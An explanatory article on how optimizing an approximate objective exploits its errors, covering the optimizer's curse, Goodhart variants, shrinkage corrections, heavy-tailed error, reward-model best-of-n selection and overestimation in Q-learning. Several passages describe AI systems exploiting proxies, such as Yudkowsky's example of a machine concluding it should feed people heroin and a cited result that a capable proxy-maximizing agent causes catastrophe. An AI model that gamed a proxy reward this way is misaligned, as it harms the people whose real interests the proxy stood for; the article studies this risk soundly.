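# When optimizing an approximate objective exploits the approximation's errors

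## The true goal, the estimate and the search

Optimization means searching a set of options for the one that best meets an objective. The objective might be low fuel consumption, with aircraft wing shapes as the options, or strong binding to a protein, with drug molecules as the options. Often nobody can score every option on the objective itself. Measuring how a wing behaves takes a wind tunnel or a very long simulation, which a manufacturer can afford for only a handful of shapes out of millions. So the engineer scores the rest with a less expensive estimate and picks the shape with the highest score. The estimate is wrong in places, so a shape can score highest because it is good or because the estimate overrates it. The harder the engineer searches for a high score, the more chances there are of picking an overrated shape.

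The agent is whoever or whatever does the choosing, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software. The agent's true goal, V, is the function that gives each option its real worth. The estimate, U, is an easily computed substitute for V that the agent uses to rank options. The agent wants exactly what V measures, so only the estimate can be wrong. The error at an option is U minus V, which is positive where the agent overrates the option and negative where the agent underrates it. The search is the procedure that looks for options with a high estimate, and it gets stronger as it covers more options or runs longer.

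An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate can lose out in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Disappointment* is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Either can occur without the other. If the agent overrates every option by exactly 10 points, its disappointment is 10 but its regret is zero, because it still ranks the options correctly. If option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8, but the agent rates A at 7 and B at 8, it picks B and gets the 8 it expected, so its disappointment is zero and its regret is 2.

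A *reversal* occurs when a stronger search finds an option with a higher estimate but a lower true value than the option a weaker search found. An agent facing a reversal would do better to search less, whereas one that suffers regret without a reversal may still gain by searching harder.

### Why the agent has to estimate

V has a definite value at every option, but an agent usually relies on an estimate because it rarely has the resources for the experiment or calculation needed to find that value. For example, a finite calculation would give the outcome of perfect play from a chess position, but for most positions that calculation is far too large to finish.

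V may also be uncomputable, which means that no program can return its value for every option, even with unlimited time and memory. A general method can then only approximate V. Some proposals for advanced AI would give a machine a goal of this kind. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents smaller than the world they act in, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask whether a design that would work if it maximized some function exactly is safe if it only approximates doing so.

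### A worked example: the longest-running program

Suppose the options are computer programs, and V is the number of steps a program runs before it halts, or zero if it never halts. The agent wants a program that runs as long as possible and then stops. This goal is precise, since every program either halts eventually or runs forever. Yet no program can compute V for every option. If one could, it could be used to determine whether any given program halts, since V is positive only for programs that do. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every program.

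The obvious estimate comes from running each program for up to n steps and counting the steps it takes. A program that halts within n steps gets its exact value, and one still running at step n gets a score of n.

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay list the halting times of all eight three-bit programs on one simple machine, a case small enough to work through completely. Six of the programs halt and two never do.

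| Program | True value V | Estimate, n = 5 | Estimate, n = 10 | Estimate, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 010 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 111 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 001 | 0 (never halts) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 101 | 0 (never halts) | 5 | 10 | 20 |

With n at 5, six programs tie for the top score, including two that are worthless because they never halt. An agent that breaks the tie at random gets a program worth 8.8 steps on average. With n at 10, five programs tie and the average is 9. At 16, the average drops to 5.3 because only one halting program is left in the tie. From 17 on, the running time is long enough to make the estimate exact for every program that halts, but only the two that never halt get the top score, so the agent always gets zero.

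The same thing happens with any list that contains a program that never halts. No program can score more than n, and a program that never halts always scores exactly n. So these worthless programs tie for the top score at every cut-off, and raising n removes only programs that halt from the tie. For programs of a given length, there is a last step at which any of them halts, and an agent that knew this step could safely treat any program still running after it as worthless. Calude and Stay point out that no general method can compute this step. The agent could instead count every unfinished program as zero, which is a lower bound on its value.

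*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) provides the same kind of count for a collection much larger than the eight programs. It covers Turing machines (idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape) with five internal states and two symbols, each starting on a blank tape. Excluding duplicates, there are 181,385,789 machines, of which 133,005,895 never halt. An agent that picked one at random would get a machine that halts about 27% of the time. If the agent instead ran them all for 130 steps and picked at random from the top scorers, it would get a halting machine about once in 10,700 tries, because only 12,459 of the halting machines would still be running. At 4,100 steps 183 are left, and the odds fall to about one in 727,000. After 47,176,870 steps there are none. However, the few halting machines that survive a long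 run are the most valuable in the collection, which is why an agent would be tempted to pick from the top scorers.

People can still learn V for particular options even though V is uncomputable. Blanchard and colleagues worked out V for every one of those machines, with a computer-checked proof. Running the machines would not have been enough, because one of them takes more than 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps to enter an endless loop. With six states, the estimate fails on good options too. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes too many steps to write in ordinary notation, so at any cut-off a computer can reach, it gets the same score as a machine worth nothing.

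So far the agent has looked at every option, and only the cut-off has changed. To see a reversal, hold the cut-off at 20 steps and let the search widen. The agent draws some of Calude and Stay's eight programs at random, runs each for 20 steps and keeps the top scorer. Averaging over all possible draws gives these figures:

| Programs drawn | Estimate of the chosen one | Its true value | Disappointment | Regret |
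|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 1.7 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |

Going from one program to two lowers regret slightly, because the agent can now discard a program that halted immediately. Regret then climbs from the third program on. Disappointment rises from the start, so an agent that tracked only disappointment would wrongly conclude that adding the second program did harm.

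### Where the errors come from

In the halting example, the error comes from cutting a calculation short. Chess programs make the same kind of error when they look a certain number of moves ahead and guess the rest. Coarse numerical grids also cause errors. A simulation of air flowing over a wing divides the air into cells, and it misses or distorts any swirl smaller than a cell. More computing reduces both kinds of error, at least when the calculation converges on the right answer. The step count above does not converge on the right answer for programs that never halt.

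More computing does not help an agent whose estimate is a model fitted to limited data. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe an image classifier that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs. It came to associate foliage with insects and could fail when an insect appeared against another background. The paper uses the standard division of a trained model's shortfall into a sum of three nonnegative terms. *Approximation error* arises because the agent cannot express the best possible model. *Estimation error* arises because the agent fits a finite sample instead of the whole range of cases. *Optimization error* arises because the fitting procedure stops before it reaches the best fit. Maier and colleagues argue that all three are above zero in practice. That seems right, but it leaves open how large they are at the options a search would pick.

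Wrong assumptions are the hardest source of error to remove. If an agent assumes a relationship is linear when it is curved, its estimate will still be wrong no matter how much data it collects. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches V exactly.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong goal

Much of the writing on AI safety deals with a related problem, in which the designers gave the machine the wrong goal. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes between what people want, the formal target the designers wrote down, and the machine's current estimate of that target. As the machine learns, its estimate approaches the formal target, but the gap between that target and what people want stays the same. In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains, and a machine that has finished studying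 brains correctly concludes from this definition that it should feed people heroin.

Optimizing an estimate can also raise the true goal at first and then lower it. A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* gives a numerical example. Someone's well-being is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so the person has never noticed that it matters and tries to maximize x. x and y share a pool of 20 units. At the start, x is 2 and well-being is 22. Raising x to 10 leaves y at 10 and increases well-being to 30. Raising x to 20 reduces y to zero, and well-being falls to 20, below where it began.

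Whether this is a wrong goal or a wrong estimate depends on the agent's goal. If its goal is x, it will never find a problem by measuring x more carefully. If its goal is x + 2y and it used x as a shortcut, it could calculate the full sum once, at x = 20, and see the drop.

That difference limits how far theorems about wrong goals apply here. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the present state of affairs. Both results assume that the agent is trying to maximize the proxy. An agent that has the right goal but limited computing power is in a different position, because it has its own reasons to spend some of that power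 checking V.

Maier and colleagues would draw the line elsewhere, because they treat estimation error as a second way of getting the objective wrong and apply the same mathematics of over-optimization to both. This makes sense for the search, since a procedure that climbs toward high values of U works the same way whatever causes the gap between U and V. But the cause matters when someone tries to repair the damage.

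### Goodhart's law

People discuss both problems under the name of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Armstrong notes that the phrase covers two claims of very different strength. The modest claim is that maximizing a proxy differs from maximizing the goal, so there will be some regret. The strong claim is that maximizing the proxy far enough does positive harm, as when a factory that should make nails gets credit for every straight piece of metal and ends up making hardly any nails. Evidence of regret is therefore not enough to show harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between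 proxy and goal does not establish that maximizing one maximizes the other, but that this does not mean every proxy turns harmful or stronger optimization always lowers the true value.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). One involves interventions that break a causal link, and another involves other agents who game the measure. The other two, which they call regressional and extremal, require only an agent, an estimate and a search.

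In the regressional variant, the estimate is the true value plus random noise. An option with a very high estimate probably has both a high true value and favorable noise, so its true value tends to fall short of the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is also fairly mild, since in their simple model the agent suffers disappointment and regret, but options with higher estimates still have higher true values on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not feel like what Goodhart's law was originally about. The objection is reasonable, since noise misleads an agent even when nobody is exerting any pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match the original discussion.

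In the extremal variant, the relation between the estimate and the true value can reverse. The agent learned that relation from ordinary options, but the search takes it to extraordinary ones, where the relation is different. The agent may have fitted a simple curve that works well over the range it observed and badly outside it. Or the world may change at some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Demski and Garrabrant use basketball to illustrate the regressional case: a team that drafts on height alone will get decent players, though worse ones than their height suggested. In the extremal case, the same rule might select someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 meters, who needed leg braces to walk.

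The halting programs, like Wadlow, are an example of the extremal variant. The step count is exact for every program that halts before the cut-off and wrong only at the top score, where the search ends up. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because it may not show up under weak optimization. Here, an agent that drew one program, and then two, would see its results improve.

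## Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Ordinary noise is enough to make an agent overrate the option it picks. Suppose the agent's estimates are unbiased, meaning that the error for each option would average zero over many repeated estimates. If the agent chose an option in advance, that option would turn out, on average, as well as its estimate suggested. But the option with the highest estimate would turn out worse on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business decisions, where a $50,000 consulting study might stand in for an analysis that would cost millions, and they suggested that the curse may be one reason decision makers distrust such studies.

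*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the agent picks option A, and the truly best option is B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, since the agent picked A, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. B's error averages zero because which option is B does not depend on the estimates, so the overestimate of A must average zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever another option has some chance of beating B's estimate. The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or to be independent of each other.

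### How large the disappointment gets

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, an agent chooses among three options that are all worth zero. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the largest of three random draws and averages 0.85. Since the option is worth zero, the agent's average disappointment is also 0.85. If the errors were ten times as large, it would be 8.5.

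The more options there are, the more the best-looking one tends to be overrated. The highest of n estimates falls below a given level only if all n do, so the probability that it does is a single estimate's probability raised to the power n. The averages in this table follow from that rule.

| Options | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
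| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The last column is an upper bound. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all n options. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, each term in that sum averages e^(t²/2), so e^(t × largest error) averages at most n × e^(t²/2). Because the exponential curves upward, e^(t × average largest error) is also at most n × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average largest error is at most (ln n)/t + t/2. Setting t = √(2 ln n) minimizes this bound, giving √(2 ln n). If the errors have standard deviation σ, the bound is σ√(2 ln n). The bound also holds when the errors are correlated, and when the options differ in value, because the disappointment is the error at the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest error.

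With normal errors, the disappointment keeps growing as options are added, but very slowly. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

The best-looking option tends to be less overrated when the estimates share errors. If an oil company compares several ways of developing one field, a mistake about how much oil is there raises or lowers every estimate together. Ben-Haim reproduces a two-option example from the original article, in which the options are equally good and each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent then picks an overrated option. If the errors always match, the agent picks an overrated option only 50% of the time, and the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the agent picks an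 overrated option every time.

Real differences between the options also reduce how much the best-looking one is overrated. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values, again with an estimation error whose standard deviation was 1. Their simulation had a mistake, which they corrected (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a consultant, Tim Nieman, alerted them.

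| Gap between neighboring options | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction makes the curse more persistent than the article had suggested. At a gap of 1, the disappointment is more than twice the printed figure. (Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the old numbers.)

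### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and the error has standard deviation e. Bayes' theorem then gives

corrected estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (U − m).

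This correction is called shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward the prior mean. The fraction in brackets is near 1 when the error is small compared with the spread of true values, and near 0 when the error is large. The corrected estimate is the average true value of options that would have produced the estimates the agent saw. The agent chooses from those same estimates, so learning that an option came first gives it no new information. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the average disappointment is zero, however many options there are.

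Whether the correction improves the choice is another matter. If the error has the same standard deviation at every option, the agent shrinks every estimate by the same fraction, and the ranking stays as it was. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 5. The correction then halves every estimate. Without it, an agent that picks the highest estimate gets these results on average:

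| Options | Estimate of the chosen one | Its true value | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 10.88 | 5.44 | 5.44 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 17.73 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 3.67 |
| 1,000 | 22.92 | 11.46 | 11.46 | 4.75 |

An agent that applied the correction would pick the same option from the ten but expect 5.44 instead of 10.88. This would eliminate its disappointment without changing its regret. The regret comes from noise in the estimates, not from the curse, and only better estimates could reduce it. The true value of the chosen option also keeps rising as the search widens, so the agent has no reason to search less. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) likewise describes the problem as an overly optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision.

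An inflated forecast can still do damage if someone uses it to decide how much to spend. Companies that run many online experiments face this problem when they launch the version that tested best and report its measured gain. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for such experiments depends on whether the company wants to value the winner accurately or minimize regret.

The correction can change the choice when errors differ in size. With the same prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 5, consider an agent with two options. The first has an estimate of 10 and an error with standard deviation 10. Its shrinkage fraction is 25/125, so its corrected estimate is 2. The second has an estimate of 8 and an error with standard deviation 1. Its shrinkage fraction is 25/26, so its corrected estimate is about 7.7. An agent that used the uncorrected estimates would choose the first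 option and lose about 5.7 points of expected value.

A search that ignores the size of the errors favors options that the agent knows little about. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent estimates them with an error of standard deviation 2. The other five are worth −20 each, with an error of standard deviation 100. All ten estimates are unbiased, yet the agent will pick one of the bad options about 90% of the time, because the highest of their five estimates averages about 96. Its average result is about −17, whereas picking at random would average −5. The correction fixes this if the agent has the right numbers. With a prior mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which match the ten options, a noisy estimate of 96 shrinks to about −3, while a precise estimate of 12 barely changes.

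### When the correction is itself wrong

The remedy needs a prior and an error size for every option, and an agent can get either wrong. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. In the example with estimates of 10 and 8, an agent that thought the first error had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10 would correct the first estimate to 9.6 and choose that option. It would make the same choice if it knew the error sizes but used a prior standard deviation of 50 instead of 5.

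Yudkowsky objects more generally that the correction is also an estimate, so the search selects for its errors too. If the prior or the assumed error sizes are badly wrong somewhere, a search over a very wide space will tend to find the options where those flaws raise the corrected estimate.

Considering more options can lead an agent to a worse choice, even when it corrects its estimates with the right formula and the right prior. Suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent believes that every estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1. This is right for 990 of the options, but for the other ten the standard deviation is 30. The agent picks the option with the highest corrected estimate. If it considers ten options drawn at random, it will probably not meet any of the bad ten, and the true value of its pick averages about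 7.3. If it considers all 1,000, one of the bad ten will almost always have the highest corrected estimate, and the average drops to about 1.8.

Estimation errors harm an agent's choices when they favor some options over others, and a few such errors are enough to mislead a wide search. An agent that shrinks all its estimates by the same wrong fraction will forecast badly but still rank the options correctly.

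Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so under selection. Their method lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, so the result depends less on a single prior. That should help when the prior fits all but a few experiments, but the analyst still has to supply the error sizes.

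Ben-Haim proposes doing without a prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value, then chooses the option whose estimate can be off by the largest multiple of its typical error without the value falling below that minimum. If the minimum is 5, the estimate of 10 with a typical error of 10 can be off by half its typical error, and the estimate of 8 with a typical error of 1 can be off by three times its typical error, so the agent takes the second. This avoids the question of where the prior comes from, but it is just as vulnerable to a wrong error size. The choice also depends on the minimum. If it were 7.9, the agent would take the first option.

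### Why the tails of the error matter

The errors so far have been normally distributed, so very large ones are extremely rare. If an error is at least four standard deviations above average, the chance that it is at least five above is under 1%. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that strong selection can have opposite results depending on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size increases.

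In this model, each option's estimate is its true value plus an error that is independent of the true value. The agent picks at random among the options whose estimates exceed a threshold, and raising the threshold makes selection stronger. Taking the best of n options has a similar effect as n grows, since the top estimate rises with n.

Strong selection works if the error has a light tail, meaning precisely that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t increases. Normal errors meet this condition. If the true values also have a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options increases without limit as the acceptance threshold rises.

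If the error has a heavy tail and the true values have a much lighter one, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options as selection gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues assume here that the true values have a finite mean and that the error is *subexponential*, meaning that for very large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. Incomes and other quantities that follow a power law behave this way. When the sum of two is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. The true values' tail must be lighter in the sense that, for some p greater than 1, t^p times the chance of a true value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows.

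To illustrate the difference, suppose half the options are worth 1 and half are worth −1. In one version, the error is normal with standard deviation 1. In the other, it is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. The table gives the share of accepted options that are worth 1.

| Bar for the estimate | Good options, normal error | Good options, heavy-tailed error |
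|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 96% | 80% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 51% |

To clear a bar of 100, a good option needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101. A normal error is vastly more likely to exceed 99 than 101, so nearly every option that clears the bar is good. With the heavy-tailed error, the two chances are almost equal, so clearing the bar barely changes the chance that an option is good. In the heavy-tailed column, the agent does best with a bar of 2 and worse with a higher one. Thomas and Kwa (2023) describe the same rise and fall in an example with continuous values in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that began this work.

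The word "catastrophic" in both titles overstates the theorem's result. A commenter on the post objected that ending up where you started is not very bad. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill entirely while learning another. Independent error cannot push the result below the average of all options. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to the post, gives a simple proof. For any fixed size of error, an option clears the bar only if its true value exceeds some level, and discarding the options below that level can only raise the average. This holds for every size of error, so it holds overall.

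The result therefore depends heavily on the independence assumption, which critics attack. Another commenter on the post pointed out that the failures people worry about are typically extremal. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people in ordinary life, but not in a world full of artificial faces. The authors agreed that independence is a strong assumption and that they had set out to model only the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

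Requiring the error to average zero at every true value is not an adequate substitute. Yudkowsky's ten options had unbiased normal errors, and the agent did much worse than random because the worst options had the largest errors. Kwa and colleagues offer a subtler case. True values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For values between −1 and 1 the error is normal with standard deviation 2, and for all other values there is no error at all. Removing the errors at the best options sounds like an improvement, but it means that nearly all very high estimates belong to mediocre options. The average true value of the accepted options can then no longer rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since within the noisy band an option near 1 needs the least luck to clear the bar. Their conclusion stands either way.)

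Some measurements suggest that errors that depend on quality are a greater danger in practice than heavy-tailed errors. Developers of language models train a *reward model* to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then use it to choose between answers or train the language model further. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, including one from the OpenAssistant project. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, which suggests light-tailed errors. If those errors were also independent of quality, picking answers with ever higher scores would keep improving the results. Heavy tails would matter for training too, where they can make the usual penalty for straying from the original model ineffective.

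Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool can reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and kept the one that an OpenAssistant reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and some of these score highly for reasons unrelated to being correct. Heavy-tailed error could also make accuracy rise and then fall, but given the tails that Kwa and colleagues measured, the extremal variant, in which errors depend on the kind of answer, is the more likely explanation.

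### When one maximum feeds into another

In a one-off choice where the errors all have the same standard deviation, picking the best-looking option leads to disappointment but no avoidable regret. This stops being true when the agent uses the estimated value of that option to calculate something else. Suppose it must choose between a door with a prize worth exactly 0.5 behind it and a door that leads to a further choice among ten worthless options. The agent estimates the value of each of the ten with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If it values the second door at the highest of those estimates, it expects 1.54 on average, and about 97% of the time it picks that door and gets nothing. Taking the highest estimate is a good way to choose among the ten options, since their errors have the same standard deviation, but that estimate is too high to use as the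 value of the door.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), takes a maximum of this kind at every step. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After taking an action, it moves that estimate toward

reward received + γ × highest Q in the next situation,

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the estimates for the next situation contain noise, the highest is too high on average. The agent passes that excess back to the situation before, where it can affect another maximum, and so on. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

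In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette. The agent could choose from 170 bets, almost all with an average loss of about 5 cents per dollar, or stop playing for a reward of $0. The discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The overestimates persist partly because the learning rate was 1 divided by the number of updates so far. If all the bets are overvalued by the same amount, each update puts 95% of that excess back into the estimate, so with this learning rate even 100,000 updates remove only about half of it. A learning rate that declined more slowly brought the values down to about $9.60, still far above zero. Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values if it can store a separate number for every action and keep updating all of them forever, but an agent that acted on its estimates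 in the meantime would keep betting.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that estimation errors from any source can make the highest estimate too high, even when the rewards aren't noisy. If m actions have the same true value, and their estimates are right on average across the actions but not all correct, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. This bound holds for every such set of estimates, even if the errors are not independent.

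Overestimating every value by the same amount would do no harm, but bootstrapping spreads errors of different sizes through the estimates, so the agent misjudges which situations are better than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a program that learns Atari video games by Q-learning with a neural network. In some games, its value estimates rose far above the rewards it went on to collect, and its scores fell at about the time the overestimation began. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not have caused the overestimation.

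*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this asymmetry. It derives separate bounds on how long overestimates and underestimates can last during learning, and the bound for underestimates is tighter. These are worst-case bounds, so a particular run may not follow this pattern.

### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

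Van Hasselt's solution is to choose an option using one set of estimates and estimate its value using another. The agent splits its data at random into two halves and estimates every option's value separately from each. It selects the option with the highest estimate in the first half, then uses the second half's estimate of that option's value. Luck in the first half may have put the option on top, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second half, so the second estimate is unbiased. Since the selected option's true value cannot exceed that of the best option, the method never overestimates the best available value on average, and it underestimates it whenever there is some chance of selecting an inferior option.

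In the two-door example, the agent would pick the best-looking of the ten worthless options and estimate its value again. If the fresh error also has a standard deviation of 1, the new estimate averages zero and exceeds 0.5 only 31% of the time, so the agent's rate of choosing the wrong door falls from 97% to 31%. If the agent were only choosing among the ten options, re-estimating its pick would remove the disappointment but wouldn't change the choice.

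Double Q-learning applies this at every update, using two tables of estimates trained on separate experiences. In the roulette test, it approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, its estimate for the starting square was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, but it earned much more because its errors misled the agent less.

The method works only to the extent that the two sets of errors are independent. If an agent ran each program for 20 steps to choose one, then ran the chosen program for 20 steps again to evaluate it, a program that never halts would get the same worthless score both times. The problem is milder in Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' adaptation of double estimation to DQN. Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of the same network, which DQN already kept, and the older copy shares many of the network's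 mistakes. On 49 Atari games, Double DQN cut overestimation by a factor of three to five and raised median performance by 20%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But in *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in all but one of 57 games.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network but learned from different samples of experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47, with an overall score 31% above that of Double DQN. They then gave each set its own network. Overestimation fell much further, often turning into underestimation, but the overall gain shrank to 23%. When they also gave each network its own store of experience, overestimation fell again and the agent played poorly. Splitting the data and the network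 makes the two sets of errors more independent, but it also leaves each network with less to learn from. Beyond some point, the worse estimates hurt the agent more than the reduced bias helps it.

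## How accurate an estimate must be

Suppose an agent knows that its estimate is never off by more than some amount ε, in either direction, at any option. Picking the option with the highest estimate then costs it at most 2ε of true value. To see why, let A be the option it picks and B the truly best one. A's estimate is at most V(A) + ε, and B's is at least V(B) − ε. Since the agent picked A, A's estimate is at least as high as B's. Together these facts give

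V(A) + ε ≥ U(A) ≥ U(B) ≥ V(B) − ε,

so the regret, V(B) − V(A), is at most 2ε.

The agent can lose the full 2ε even with only two options. Suppose ε is 1, A is worth 0, and B is worth 2. If the agent overrates A by 1 and underrates B by 1, it estimates both at 1. If it then breaks the tie in favor of A, it loses 2.

The bound holds however the errors are distributed and however many options there are, so a stronger search cannot raise the regret above 2ε.

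A regret of 2ε can still leave the agent worse off than before it searched. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* where the true value is x + y and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The agent does best with about 3.32 of each. If it scores options by x alone, it ends up with about 4.25 of x and none of y. That is a small gain if it started with 2 of each, but a loss if it started with 3 of each. An agent that knows ε can avoid such losses by switching only when the new option's estimate exceeds the current one's by more than 2ε, because errors alone cannot produce a gap that large.

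### Accurate everywhere or accurate on average

In a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a blog post introducing a paper, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued from the 2ε bound that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If an approximation is close everywhere, optimizing it gives a nearly optimal result, so serious trouble requires some region where the approximation is not even roughly right. Wentworth's example is the story of a British bounty on dead snakes. The number of dead snakes was a fair measure of progress while people hunted wild ones, but it became useless once they started farming snakes for the reward.

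*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. A reader responded to the post with the same argument. The 2ε bound rules out this divergence if "slightly different" means that the two systems give nearly the same score to every possible outcome, but allows it if they agree about ordinary outcomes and disagree about strange ones.

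Wentworth is right that a uniformly small error is harmless, but an estimate can be safe even if its error isn't uniformly small. Kwa and colleagues proved that strong selection still works with normally distributed errors, which have no maximum size, if the errors are independent of the true values.

The bound is also hard to apply because developers seldom know the largest error of a learned estimate. Training reduces the average error over one sample of options, and testing usually measures the average error over another. Suppose an agent has a million options, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores all of them correctly except for one worthless option, which it scores at 2. Its average error is 0.000002, and the correlation between its estimates and the true values is 0.99998. If the agent searches all million options, it picks the worthless one, even though the best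 option is worth about 1.

If the agent instead draws some of the options at random and takes the one with the highest estimate, it gets these results on average:

| Options drawn | Estimate of the chosen one | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 1.010 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 1.100 | 0.900 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.000 | 0.000 |

The agent does best when it draws about a thousand options. A developer who tested the estimate on a thousand random options would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the mistake.

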